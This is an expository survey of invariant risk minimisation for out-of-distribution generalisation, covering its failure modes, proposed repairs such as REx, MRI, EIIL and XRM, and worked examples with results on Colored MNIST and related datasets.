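They repeated the experiment with spurious words linked to the label through a hidden common cause or a biased selection of examples. IRMv1 did better than ERM in all nine combinations of task and cause, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. On new texts from the training environments, it did worse by 2.2 to 11.7 points, because it gives up a feature that is still useful there.

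The film task predicts a cause from its effect, because a film's genre shapes its description. IRMv1 could still succeed because Grunenwald and colleagues kept the genres equally frequent in every environment, so conditionally invariant features were also equipredictive.

The method needs the spurious relation to vary between training environments. When Grunenwald and colleagues made the inserted word equally reliable in both environments, IRMv1 had no difference to detect and behaved like ERM. A small difference in reliability was often enough for IRMv1 to start discarding the word, and test accuracy tended to rise as the difference grew.

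They also used a naturally occurring correlation, between gender and profession in 397,000 short biographies. They paired professions such as physician and nurse, and sampled the training data so that gender matched the stereotype in 99% of biographies in one environment and 80% in the other. In the test data, gender always contradicted the stereotype. Averaged over ten pairs, accuracy was 43.4% with ERM and 78.8% with IRMv1. The gain was larger for pairs with similar biographies, where a classifier is more likely to rely on gender.

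A last experiment shows that a larger λ can reduce overall accuracy. Grunenwald and colleagues inserted the name of the actor Morgan Freeman mostly into favourable film reviews and Adam Sandler mostly into unfavourable ones. Inserting the misleading name into a test review reduced ERM's accuracy by 18.6 points on average. With IRMv1, the drop was 14.6 points at λ = 10 and 4.9 points at λ = 100. But accuracy over all the test reviews, with and without inserted names, was 73.9% for ERM, 74.5% at λ = 10 and 70.4% at λ = 100. The 4.9-point drop also overstates the robustness of the λ = 100 model, because the effects on favourable and unfavourable reviews partly cancel out.

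## When invariant risk minimisation fails, and proposed repairs

After IRM succeeded on Colored MNIST, several groups looked for simple problems on which it would fail, and they found three kinds of failure. First, the principle itself can fail when features have the same relation to the label in every training environment but a different one elsewhere. Second, IRMv1, the practical approximation, accepts some predictors that the full definition excludes. Third, limited data or a poor optimiser can keep a network from reaching the right solution during training. A repair for one kind of failure may not help with another. For example, a better optimiser won't help if the objective is lowest at the wrong predictor.

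### More spurious features than environments

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) gave the first analysis of IRM for classification. In its model, a label of 1 or −1 determines the means of two groups of hidden, normally distributed features. Within each class, the invariant features have the same mean and variance in every environment, while the mean and variance of the spurious features depend on the environment. The learner sees a mixture of all the features and has unlimited examples from each environment, so only the number of environments matters.

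Let d_s be the number of spurious features. When the mixture is linear and there are more than d_s environments, every useful linear solution to IRM's constraint ignores the spurious features, under mild conditions on the environments' variety. With d_s or fewer environments, the solution with the lowest risk uses some spurious features. If 10 of 1,000 features are invariant and the other 990 are spurious, IRM therefore needs at least 991 environments. Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem required more than 1,090 in such a case, but left open whether fewer would be enough.

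An example with two spurious features and two environments shows the reason. In environment A, the features have means 2 and 1 for positive examples, −2 and −1 for negative ones, and variance 1. In environment B, the means are 2 and 4 for positive examples, −2 and −4 for negative ones, and the variance is 2. Let s be the sum of the two features. It has means of ±3 and variance 2 in A, and means of ±6 and variance 4 in B. If the classes are equally common, the log-odds of a positive label for a normal feature with means ±m and variance v are 2ms/v:

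A: 2 · 3 · s / 2 = 3s

B: 2 · 6 · s / 4 = 3s

The sum is equipredictive in training, and classifies 98.3% of examples correctly in A and 99.9% in B. In a new environment where the means for positive examples are −2 and −1, the same rule classifies only 1.7% correctly. This failure is not due to IRMv1, because the sum satisfies the full definition in both training environments. A third environment in which both means are 1 and the variance is 1 would show that the sum is not equipredictive in general, because the log-odds there are 2s, unlike in A and B.

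Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that a predictor using no invariant features can satisfy the constraint and make fewer errors in training than the best invariant predictor. In the example, a predictor based on an invariant feature with means ±1 and variance 1 would be right only 84% of the time.

The sum's distribution within each class differs between A and B, which is evidence against the sum that IRM doesn't use. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) presents two algorithms that use this kind of evidence. The first averages the positive examples in each environment. These averages differ only in spurious directions, so the directions in which they don't vary contain the invariant features. This algorithm needs d_s + 1 environments, as IRM does, but avoids IRM's difficult optimisation. The second compares covariances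 within a class. The invariant features contribute the same amount in every environment, so subtracting one environment's covariance matrix from another's leaves only the spurious directions. Two environments are enough if the variances of the spurious features differ between them. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) extends the first algorithm to k classes, where it needs only about d_s/k + 1 environments.

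*Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) studies a more general model, in which the covariances of the spurious features are partly random. Its algorithm divides the environments into small groups and uses a new group in each round to discard directions whose within-class covariances differ between that group's environments. A spurious combination that happens to match in one group is unlikely to match in the next, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of d_s. ERM and IRM can fail in this model with d_s or fewer environments. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues mention a simpler algorithm that needs only a constant number of environments, but they consider it too brittle to use outside their model.

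### A predictor that changes outside the training data

For nonlinear mixtures, having many training environments isn't enough to guarantee an invariant predictor. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that looks invariant in training but isn't. They draw a ball around the average spurious features of each class in each environment, large enough to hold nearly all the examples. The representation outputs only the invariant features inside the balls and all the features outside them, where the predictor does what ERM would do.

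With 1,000 spurious features of variance 1 and balls of radius 39, the bound implies that fewer than three training examples in 100 trillion fall outside the balls. The IRMv1 penalty shrinks with the square of this fraction, so it is practically zero. But in an environment far from all the training environments, almost every example falls outside the balls. If the spurious correlations there are reversed and strong enough, the error approaches or exceeds 97.5%.

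This proves that such a predictor exists, not that training would find it. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the result to several alternatives to IRM, and no penalty that depends only on the training distributions can detect what a network does elsewhere. The construction also needs environments that barely overlap. They conclude that the training environments must roughly cover the possible ones, but ERM could then be expected to do just as well.

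### What the linear penalty accepts

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) describes a failure of IRMv1 that isn't caused by having too few environments. The example reduces Colored MNIST to two binary features, shape and colour. These features and the label each take the value 1 or −1. Shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every environment, while colour disagrees with it at a rate β that varies by environment. The training environments have β = 0.2 and β = 0.25, so shape predicts the label better than colour in both.

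Let a predictor output a when shape and colour both equal 1, and b when shape equals 1 and colour equals −1. In the two opposite cases it outputs −a and −b. For squared error, the IRMv1 penalty is zero in an environment when the average of f·(Y − f) is zero, which works out as

(0.9 − β)a − (0.9 − 0.8β)a² + (β − 0.1)b − (0.1 + 0.8β)b² = 0

This equation is linear in β, so a predictor that satisfies it for two values of β satisfies it for all of them. Even infinitely many environments of this kind can't rule out any further predictors. Collecting the terms that contain β gives

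(a − b) · (0.8(a + b) − 1) = 0

so either a = b or a + b = 1.25. Together with the remaining terms, this leaves four solutions. Two ignore colour: (0, 0) and (0.8, 0.8). The other two use it: (0.956, 0.294) and (0.294, 0.956).

The table compares ERM with the solutions that matter. The loss is half the squared error, and in the test environment colour predicts the wrong label 90% of the time.

| Predictor | a | b | Loss, β = 0.2 | Loss, β = 0.25 | Loss, β = 0.9 |
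|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, full definition | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, linear version | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The linear version of IRM selects the third predictor because it has the lowest training loss of the four solutions. This predictor depends on colour more than the ERM predictor does and has a higher test loss. Increasing the penalty weight λ makes the problem worse, because it moves IRMv1 from the ERM solution towards this one. Adding environments changes the choice only if it raises the average β above about 0.29.

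The penalty does not detect the predictor's dependence on colour because two errors cancel. At β = 0.2, the average label is 0.946 when shape and colour both equal 1, and 0.385 when only shape equals 1, so the predictor is slightly overconfident in the first case and underconfident in the second. It would fail the full definition, which applies to each output value separately, but the linear version constrains only a weighted sum of the errors.

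All the predictors in the table except the constant one classify by shape, so they are right 90% of the time in every environment, but their confidence is unreliable. In the test environment, when shape and colour agree, the linear version gives its predicted label a probability of 98% but is right only half the time.

Kamath and colleagues also trained networks on a version of Colored MNIST with these error rates. IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, so IRMv1 lost its advantage but did not do worse, as the theory would predict. IRMv1 was clearly better on the original Colored MNIST, but they point out that Arjovsky and colleagues had used test accuracy to choose its settings. When Kamath and colleagues chose the settings using only the training environments, the selected network had a higher test loss than a predictor that always outputs 0.

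One repair adds a penalty on differences in loss between environments. The shape-only predictor has the same loss in both training environments, while the one that uses colour does not. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove that adding this penalty leaves only the fully invariant predictors in every two-bit problem of this kind. Because the user then has a second penalty weight to tune, they also developed an optimiser that adjusts the weights during training.

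The full definition can also lead to the wrong choice. In another example by Kamath and colleagues, two features take the values −1, 0 and 1. In every environment, given either feature, the average label is 0.3 times that feature's value. No predictor that uses both features is invariant. The first feature gives a loss of 0.47 in every environment, while the second gives a loss from 0.455 to 0.50, depending on how often it is zero. If the second feature is rarely zero in the training environments, IRM selects it, although the first has the lower worst-case loss.

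### When the invariant features determine the label

In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021), Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues examined problems without the label noise of Colored MNIST. They call invariant features *fully informative* if the rest of the input adds nothing about the label once these features are known. They argue that this is true of most human-labelled datasets, because someone labelling a photo of an animal doesn't need the background if they can see the animal clearly.

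In their smallest example, the label equals an invariant bit, and a spurious bit agrees with it at a rate that varies by environment. One classifier gives the invariant bit a weight of 1 and the spurious bit a weight of 0.9, and answers 1 when the weighted sum exceeds 0.95. It is right for all four combinations of the bits, so no other classifier can do better in any environment, and IRM accepts it however many environments there are. But if the spurious feature is colour intensity and a new environment contains an intensity of 2, the sum is 1.8 when the invariant bit is 0, and the classifier wrongly answers 1.

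Ahuja and colleagues prove that ERM and IRM both succeed in linear problems of this type if the training data cover every value of the invariant and spurious features. If new environments can contain new spurious values, both fail. If the invariant features can also take new values, and a gap separates the classes in training, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee success, because many boundaries fit in the gap and classify the new values differently. Linear regression is easier because sufficiently varied data determine the whole line.

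Their repair adds an *information bottleneck*, which favours representations that carry less information. Among the invariant predictors with low enough error, it selects the one whose output has the lowest entropy. In the two-bit example, if the bits agree 90% of the time, the pair carries 1.47 bits of information and the invariant bit carries 1. The spurious bit also carries 1, but it can't predict the label perfectly. The lowest-entropy representation with no errors is therefore the invariant bit.

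The bottleneck can't replace the invariance condition. Suppose the label depends on two invariant bits and some noise, and a single spurious bit copies the label with fewer errors than the noise introduces. The spurious bit is both more compact and more accurate than the two invariant bits, so the only reason to reject it is that its relation to the label changes across environments.

In practice, Ahuja and colleagues add the variance of the network's output to the IRMv1 loss, because a normal distribution has the highest entropy of any distribution with that variance. The table gives their test accuracies.

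| Data | ERM | IRMv1 | ERM with bottleneck | IRMv1 with bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, noisy labels | 16.8% | 67.0% | 50.2% | 67.7% |
| Colored MNIST, no label noise | 60.3% | 61.5% | 71.8% | 71.8% |
| Wildlife cameras | 49.8% | 54.6% | 56.4% | 54.1% |
| COCO (photographs of objects) | 22.7% | 18.5% | 31.7% | 25.1% |

Results on the two versions of Colored MNIST fit the theory, with invariance mattering most when labels are noisy and the bottleneck mattering most when they aren't. Combining them is less reliable elsewhere. In one artificial linear test with six environments, the combination had an error of 43%, compared with 2% for the bottleneck alone. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that better tuning would help, and acknowledge that their method inherits the weaknesses of the IRMv1 penalty.

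*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity for named variables. Under two conditions on the environments, a set of variables is invariant exactly when it contains all the direct causes of the target and nothing that the target influences. Many sets may qualify, and the smallest contains only the direct causes. In a causal graph without hidden causes, the extra variables in a larger set add no information about the target once the direct causes are known. The sets therefore predict the target equally well, so the modeller needs another criterion, such as size, to choose between them.

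### Features that identify the environment

IRM compares environments only at feature values that occur in more than one of them, so it makes no comparison when a representation takes different values in each environment. In the extreme case, Φ(X) equals the environment label E. Y is then independent of E given Φ(X), because Φ(X) determines E.

*Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduces a version of Colored MNIST in which a network can predict the label by recognising the environment. The label is 1 for 90% of the images in one training environment and 10% in the other, so the environment predicts the label better than shape does. A third colour helps the network recognise the environment. The parameter ρ is the share of images with the typical colour for their label and environment. The original Colored MNIST doesn't reveal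 this weakness of invariant risk minimisation, because its two training environments are so similar that a network can hardly tell them apart.

The repair adds a penalty that matches the representation's distribution across environments within each class. This excludes a representation that outputs the environment, because its distribution for images with the same label differs between environments. The table gives accuracies in a test environment where the labels are balanced.

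| Method | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.85 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.2% | 27.8% | 24.6% |
| Adversarial matching within classes | 30.4% | 29.5% | 25.5% |
| IRMv1 | 58.0% | 50.6% | 49.3% |
| IRMv1 with adversarial matching | 70.2% | 63.9% | 49.3% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.1% | 73.5% | 73.6% |

Matching alone was little better than ERM, and the combination brought no gain at ρ = 0.9. Guo and colleagues describe the relation between shape and label as invariant, but it can't be invariant in this dataset. They flip a quarter of the labels, so a fixed relation would allow at most 75% of the images in any environment to have the label 1. Shape could still be conditionally invariant, which may be why the added penalty helps.

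### Conserving the average prediction within each class

A proposal from 2022 changes the invariance condition itself. Huh and Baidya, in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, argue that IRM makes environments agree only indirectly. With squared error, the full definition requires the average label at each output value o to equal o. Every environment meets the same standard, so they all agree. The linear version keeps only

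average of f·Y = average of f², in each environment

The right-hand side can change from one environment to another, so the left-hand side can too, and nothing enforces invariance across environments. Huh and Baidya consider this a basic design flaw.

Their alternative, called MRI, requires the average prediction for each label, E[f(X) | Y], to be the same in every environment. The practical version, MRI-v1, requires only that the average of f·Y is the same. In the two-bit problem this average is

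0.9a − 0.1b + β(b − a)

The risk is equal for two different values of β only if a = b, which excludes every predictor that uses colour. The best remaining predictor is a = b = 0.8, which the linear version of IRM missed.

For linear problems, Huh and Baidya prove that MRI-v1 removes all d_s spurious features if there are more than d_s sufficiently varied environments. The invariant features contribute the same amount to the average of f·Y in every environment, so the spurious features' contribution must also be constant. Each additional environment adds one linear equation for the spurious features' weights, and d_s independent equations force these weights to zero. The proof doesn't assume normal distributions or binary labels. But it requires as many environments as Rosenfeld and colleagues found necessary for IRM, so MRI-v1 corrects the linear approximation without reducing the number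 of environments needed.

The experimental results depended heavily on the optimiser. Huh and Baidya tried the usual squared penalty and the *augmented Lagrangian* method, which adds to that penalty a term that builds up as long as the model violates the constraint, so a moderate penalty weight is enough. The table gives test accuracies.

| Data | IRMv1, penalty | IRMv1, Lagrangian | MRI-v1, penalty | MRI-v1, Lagrangian |
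|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, 25% label noise | 23% | 66% | 63% | 65% |
| Colored MNIST, 10% label noise | 52% | 91% | 86% | 90% |
| Artificial shapes and textures | 52% | 77% | 85% | 86% |

On both versions of Colored MNIST, the better optimiser eliminated MRI-v1's accuracy advantage, so IRMv1 had scored low there mostly because training had failed. The approximation still affected confidence. With 10% label noise, the test loss was 0.47 for IRMv1 and 0.29 for MRI-v1, compared with 0.24 for a network trained on data without the spurious correlation. On two collections of real photographs, neither method improved significantly on ERM.

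MRI's condition is close to the older class-conditional matching, but constrains only the average of the final output. It also relies on the same assumptions. Huh and Baidya state that label frequencies and the distribution of the invariant features must not change between environments.

In the earlier linear example with the cause X₁ and the effect X₂, they do change, because the noise variance σ² differs between environments. For the rule aX₁ + bX₂, the average of f·Y is σ²(a + 2b), which is the same in both environments only if a + 2b = 0. The prediction is then uncorrelated with Y, so the best MRI-v1 can do is always predict 0, whereas IRM finds X₁.

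MRI's constraint therefore returns to class-conditional matching. So do the algorithms of Wang and colleagues and of Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, who present their theorem as a justification for matching methods. Most of the problems used to criticise IRM have fixed label frequencies and conditionally invariant features, so a researcher can impose either IRM's condition or class-conditional matching, whichever is easier to enforce. Matching is often easier because it uses more of the data, including variances within a class. These results don't show that matching is better when the distribution of the label's causes changes, which is a central case for IRM.

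### Limited data and difficult training

Exact invariance is fragile with finite samples. Kamath and colleagues took three two-bit environments in which shape was wrong 25% of the time and the linear version of IRM finds the shape-only predictor. They then changed the error rates slightly, as sampling would, so that shape was wrong 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1% of the time. No useful predictor satisfied the invariance constraint any longer, and the method returned the constant 0. IRMv1 with a finite λ tolerates small differences, but λ has to suit the amount of data.

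Large networks can satisfy the invariance constraint too easily on the training data. With squared error, the IRMv1 penalty is zero for any network that reproduces every training label exactly, whatever features it uses. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove a broader result for linear classifiers with far more input dimensions than training examples. In some problems with two environments, every learned classifier that fits all the training data with a margin has a worst-case error of at least 50%.

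An invariant classifier that fits the data exists in these problems, but no algorithm can reliably distinguish it from the other classifiers that fit. With so many inputs, a learned classifier is in effect a weighted sum of the training examples. It has to give weight to the examples from the first environment to fit them, and each one adds some of the spurious feature to the classifier. Wald and colleagues also give a two-stage method that doesn't fit the training data perfectly and finds a nearly invariant classifier in the same problems.

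Training can also fail because the penalty interferes with learning. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) proves, for a simple convolutional network, that IRMv1 suppresses the learning of all features when the penalty is applied from the start. It strengthens the invariant features more when it follows a longer period of ERM training, which supports the practice of beginning with ERM.

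Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), the last two of whom helped to invent IRM, similarly write in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* that the penalties in penalty methods in general are often either too strong to optimise reliably or too weak to work. They propose training a network several times, each time preventing it from using the features it has already found, and then combining all the features in one network before applying the penalty.

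*Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) considers two environments with named variables and exactly known covariances. The task is to decide whether any non-empty set of variables has the same nonzero regression coefficients in both environments. The paper proves that this is NP-hard, even when the data determine the right set uniquely. Unless P = NP, no optimiser or other algorithm can solve all such problems in time polynomial in the number of variables.

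The result concerns the worst case, and Gu and colleagues offer a method that is efficient when the variables have a simpler structure. It adds a penalty to ordinary regression, which is larger for variables that make predictions vary more between environments. As the penalty rises, the solution moves gradually from the pooled regression to the causal one. Gu and colleagues prefer this to strict invariance because a spurious feature may still improve predictions in some new environments.

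## What to hold equal, and across which environments

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment, and it takes the environments as given. Some researchers instead hold a simpler quantity equal across environments, such as the average loss. Others try to find useful environments in datasets without environment labels.

### Extrapolating from the training risks

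On Colored MNIST, a rule that predicts from colour alone has an error of 20% in one training environment and 10% in the other. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) minimises the largest risk across the training environments, which is also the largest risk across all mixtures of them. The colour rule's largest error is 20%, so group DRO selects it over the shape rule, whose error is 25% in every environment.

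*Risk extrapolation* (REx), which Krueger and colleagues proposed in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, also considers mixtures with negative weights, as long as the weights add up to 1. The assumption is that future environments will differ in the same directions as the training environments, but by more. Weights of 8 and −7 give

8 · 20% − 7 · 10% = 90%

which is exactly the colour rule's error in the test environment. The shape rule stays at 25%. The extrapolation is exact here because the frequency of every combination of shape, colour and label changes linearly with the colour's flip rate. But some negative weights correspond to no possible environment. For example, weights of 10 and −9 would give the colour rule an error of 110%.

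The minimax version, MM-REx, lets the weights go down to a limit λ_min and minimises the worst result. With m training environments, this is

(1 − m·λ_min) · maxₑ Rᵉ(f) + λ_min · Σₑ Rᵉ(f)

At λ_min = 0 the method is group DRO. As λ_min becomes more negative, differences between the risks count for more, and the colour rule's error on Colored MNIST exceeds the shape rule's once λ_min falls below −0.5. Krueger and colleagues found a simpler version, V-REx, more stable and effective:

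Σₑ Rᵉ(f) + β · (variance of the risks Rᵉ(f) across environments)

A large β may increase the risk in the easiest environment, bringing it closer to the risks in the others. Some fairness researchers want equal risks across groups for their own sake, whereas Krueger and colleagues use them to improve predictions in new environments.

Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, replace the variance with the standard deviation. With two environments, this is equivalent to MM-REx. They suggest a penalty weight of 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of environments, or 1.13 for three. With this weight, if the environments are random draws from a population, the penalised loss is at least as high as the population's average risk about 97.5% of the time. This reasoning relies on having many environments and concerns the average risk, not the worst-case risk.

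Equal risks are not enough, since a model can be equally bad everywhere. Xie and colleagues forced networks to have nearly equal risks on Colored MNIST, without rewarding low risk in the usual way. Flipping half of the labels at random, which makes shape useless, barely changed the best accuracy, so the networks had ignored shape.

### Three interventions on each variable

Krueger and colleagues prove that equal risks across environments can identify the causes of the target Y in a linear model. The training data must include three different interventions on each input, each fixing it at a constant. The inputs must include all the causes of Y, no environment may change Y's own mechanism, and the size of the noise in Y must not depend on the inputs.

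The linear example from earlier, in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, shows why the theorem asks for three. Let the noise variance σ² stay at 10, and suppose that someone fixes X₂ at a value c. The rule aX₁ + bX₂ then has the risk

10(1 − a)² + 10 + b²c²

If c is 1 in one environment and −1 in another, the risks are equal whatever the value of b. Adding an environment with c = 2 makes them equal only if b = 0. In general, the risk is a quadratic function of c, and a quadratic that isn't constant takes any given value at most twice. Three interventions on X₁ then force a to be 1, which leaves the causal rule. This theorem requires only equal risks, whereas invariant causal prediction requires the residuals to have the same distribution in every environment. The theorem still needs many interventions, since ten inputs require 30 environments.

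### Colored MNIST with other shifts added

On the original Colored MNIST, V-REx reached a test accuracy of 68.7%, compared with 66.9% for IRMv1, 66.1% for MM-REx and 22.3% for group DRO. Group DRO's low accuracy fits the calculation above, in which a mixture without negative weights still favours colour. The differences among the other three methods are small relative to the variation between runs, and all three used settings that Arjovsky and colleagues had chosen using test accuracy.

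Krueger and colleagues expected a penalty on unequal risks to have a larger advantage over IRM when the distribution of inputs also changes between environments. If only the input distribution changes, the raw input is already equipredictive, so IRM has nothing to remove. A model with limited capacity may still poorly fit inputs that are rare in the pooled data, and the penalty pushes it to fit them better.

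They tested this on three variants of Colored MNIST. Colour remained spurious in each, but the training environments also differed in the share of low digits, the mix of particular digits, or the mix of two shades of each colour. V-REx did better than IRM in all three variants. To rule out poor settings as the cause, they tried 340 random combinations of settings at each level of imbalance. At some high levels, no combination gave IRM above-chance accuracy, while only 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of combinations did so for REx in the three variants.

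### When one environment is noisier

The assumption about noise matters more than it may seem. In the original linear example, where the noise in Y differs between the environments, the rule that predicts X₁ has risks of 10 and 20, and the rule that predicts X₂ has a risk of 1 in both. Their V-REx losses are

X₁: 30 + 25β

X₂: 2

V-REx therefore prefers the spurious X₂ at every penalty strength. The result is the same if the method can combine the two inputs. The risk of aX₁ + bX₂ is

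σ² · [(1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)²] + b²

and it is equal in the two environments only if the square bracket is zero, so that a = 0 and b = 1. X₂ is the only linear rule with equal risks. Raising β moves the solution from the pooled regression, which gives X₂ a weight of 15/16, towards a weight of 1.

REx fails here because the size of the risk doesn't distinguish a model that fits badly from data that are hard to predict, as Krueger and colleagues acknowledge. In their tests, REx also did poorly on Arjovsky and colleagues' linear problems when the noise differed in this way. IRM can find X₁ because it checks whether using the same feature differently would lower the risk, and no other use of X₁ would do so in either environment, however noisy they are. A hospital with less reliable diagnoses than the others would cause the same problem for REx, because even the best model would make more errors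 there.

### Gradients and quantiles

*Gradient matching* compares how training on each environment would change the model. The gradient of the risk gives the rate at which the risk changes as each weight increases. If a feature relates to the target differently in two environments, the gradient for its weight will usually differ between them. *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) follows Koyama and Yamaguchi in penalising the variance of each weight's gradient across environments, summed over all weights.

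In the linear example, this penalty also favours X₂. When the predictor outputs X₂, the gradient is 0 for the weight on X₁ and 2 for the weight on X₂ in both environments. When it outputs X₁, the gradient for the weight on X₂ is −20 in one environment and −40 in the other. IRMv1 rejects X₂ because it requires the derivative with respect to rescaling to be zero, whereas gradient matching only requires the gradient to be the same in every environment.

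*Quantile risk minimisation* is a compromise between minimising average risk and minimising worst-case risk. In *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) treat environments as random draws from a distribution and minimise a chosen quantile of the risk. Minimising the 90% quantile means finding the predictor with the lowest bound on risk that holds in 90% of environments. This criterion also fails to select X₁ in the linear example, because X₂ has a lower risk in both training environments.

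### Splits that hide or destroy invariance

All these methods depend on how someone divided the data into environments. If an engineer pooled the two training environments of Colored MNIST and split them again at random, colour would match the label about 85% of the time in each half, and comparing the halves would not reveal that colour's relation to the label had varied. Liu and colleagues prove that adding an environment rules out no further features if the most informative features not yet ruled out have the same relation to the target there.

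An environment can also be too coarse. In one example, a model has to distinguish cats from dogs in photographs signed by the photographer. In both training environments, 90% of the cats are in water and 90% of the dogs are on grass, but the signature "Irma" goes with cats in one environment and with dogs in the other. Comparing the environments shows that the signature is spurious, but not that the background is. However, each environment is a mixture of two simpler ones, and separating these would show that the background is spurious too.

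Invariant causal prediction rules out splits on an effect of the target, and Colored MNIST shows how such a split can make a good feature look bad. Suppose an engineer puts the red images in one environment and the green images in the other. Among images whose shape indicates label 1, 75% have that label in the pooled data, but after the split the share is 94% for the red images and 35% for the green ones. Shape now has a different relation to the label in each environment, so a method that selects for invariance would reject it. Colour would pass, as would any feature that identifies the environment.

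### Inferring environments from a model's mistakes

If ordinary training tends to rely on spurious features, the resulting model can help to reveal them. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, use this idea in a method called EIIL:

1. Train a reference model on the pooled data in the ordinary way, then freeze it.
2. Give each training example a probability of belonging to the first of two environments. Adjust these probabilities to make the frozen model's IRMv1 penalty as large as possible.
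3. Train a new model from scratch on the inferred environments, using IRM or group DRO.

If the reference model uses only colour, the split that most violates invariance puts the images whose colour matches their label in one environment and the rest in the other. Colour then predicts the label correctly for every image in the first environment and for none in the second, a much clearer contrast than the 80% and 90% in the original environments. Although the split depends on the label, shape still predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in both environments, because the random colour flips are unrelated to shape and label.

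As a shortcut for large datasets, Creager and colleagues sort the examples into bins by the reference model's output, then separate the positive examples from the negative ones within each bin. The halves can be combined across bins in different ways, and Creager and colleagues note that the objective has several equally good solutions. Grouping the reference model's errors into one environment gives the useful split. Putting all the positive examples in one environment violates invariance just as much, but then no feature that predicts the label imperfectly can have the same relation to it in both environments.

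The table gives their results. The last column shows IRM on Colored MNIST, and group DRO elsewhere.

| Data | Measure | ERM | EIIL | With known environments or groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Test accuracy | 13.8% | 68.4% | 65.5% |
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% |
| CivilComments | Worst group | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% |
| Adult-Confounded | Test accuracy | 31.1% | 78.8% | not reported |

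The groups in Waterbirds are the four combinations of bird type and background, and the smallest has 56 training examples. EIIL raised accuracy for the worst group by 18 points, while average accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 96.9%. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic online comments, and the groups are the identities that a comment mentions.

For the fairness experiment, Creager and colleagues modified a dataset of 48,842 US census records from 1994, in which the task is to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. A person's subgroup, defined by race and sex, helped to predict the label in the training data, but this relation was reversed in the test data. EIIL was given no information about which attributes were sensitive. It reached 78.8% accuracy on the test data, compared with 61.3% for adversarially reweighted learning, a competing method that gives more weight to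 examples with high loss. EIIL's predicted probabilities were also closer to the actual frequencies in the test data. Because the reversal is artificial, the experiment measures whether a model relies on group membership, not how well it would predict incomes in practice.

EIIL fails if its reference model already uses the right feature. Creager and colleagues varied the label noise in Colored MNIST to control which feature the reference model used. With more than 20% noise, ordinary training produced a reference model that relied on colour, and EIIL did as well as IRM or better. With less than 10%, the reference model relied on shape and generalised well. EIIL then inferred environments in which shape was unreliable, and the model trained on them did poorly. A hand-coded reference model that used only colour worked at every noise level, but building it requires knowing which feature is spurious.

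### Finding environments without group labels

To produce a suitable reference model, training often has to stop early, before the model memorises the exceptions to the spurious pattern. Researchers have usually chosen the stopping point with a validation set that has group labels, although the method is meant to work without them. In *Discovering Environments with XRM* (2023), Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues report that EIIL's worst-group accuracy on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, was 77.8% with such a validation set and 41.7% without one.

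Their alternative, *cross-risk minimisation* (XRM), makes two networks rely increasingly on the spurious pattern:

1. Divide the training data at random and train one network on each half.
2. During training, compare each label with the prediction of the network that did not train on that example. If they differ, sometimes replace the label with the prediction, and do so more often when the prediction is confident. With two classes, a wrong prediction made with 90% confidence replaces the label 80% of the time.
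3. Try several training settings and keep the pair of networks that ends with the most replaced labels.
4. Put an example in one environment if either network gets its original label wrong, and in the other environment if both get it right.

Each network makes predictions for examples it has not trained on, so it can't get them right by memorising them. The replaced labels then teach the other network the same shortcut. Pezeshki and colleagues combined the inferred environments with the class labels to form groups for group DRO. Across Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and a language task, worst-group accuracy averaged 80.4% with these groups, 80.5% with human annotations and about 68% with only the classes. On Colored MNIST, group DRO reached 69.7% with the inferred environments and 10.1% with the original ones, in which colour always predicts the label well.

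### What pooled data cannot reveal

XRM works when a network learns the spurious feature fastest. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this assumption with four versions of the coloured digits. Shape is the feature with a stable relation to the label in two of them, and colour is in the other two. The first two columns of percentages show how often each feature matches the label in the pooled training data.

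| Stable feature | Shape matches | Colour matches | ERM, test | XRM with group DRO, test | Stable feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 85% | 37% | 71% | 75% |
| Colour | 75% | 85% | 85% | 57% | 85% |
| Shape | 85% | 75% | 67% | 82% | 85% |
| Colour | 85% | 75% | 75% | 40% | 75% |

The first two rows have the same pooled training data, as do the last two. In one row of each pair, shape causes the label and the label causes colour. In the other, colour causes the label and the label causes shape. Both structures make shape and colour independent given the label, so they can produce identical data. No algorithm that receives only the pooled examples can distinguish the two rows, and the right answer for one is wrong for the other. XRM does better when shape is stable, because networks learn colour faster, and ordinary training does better when colour is stable.

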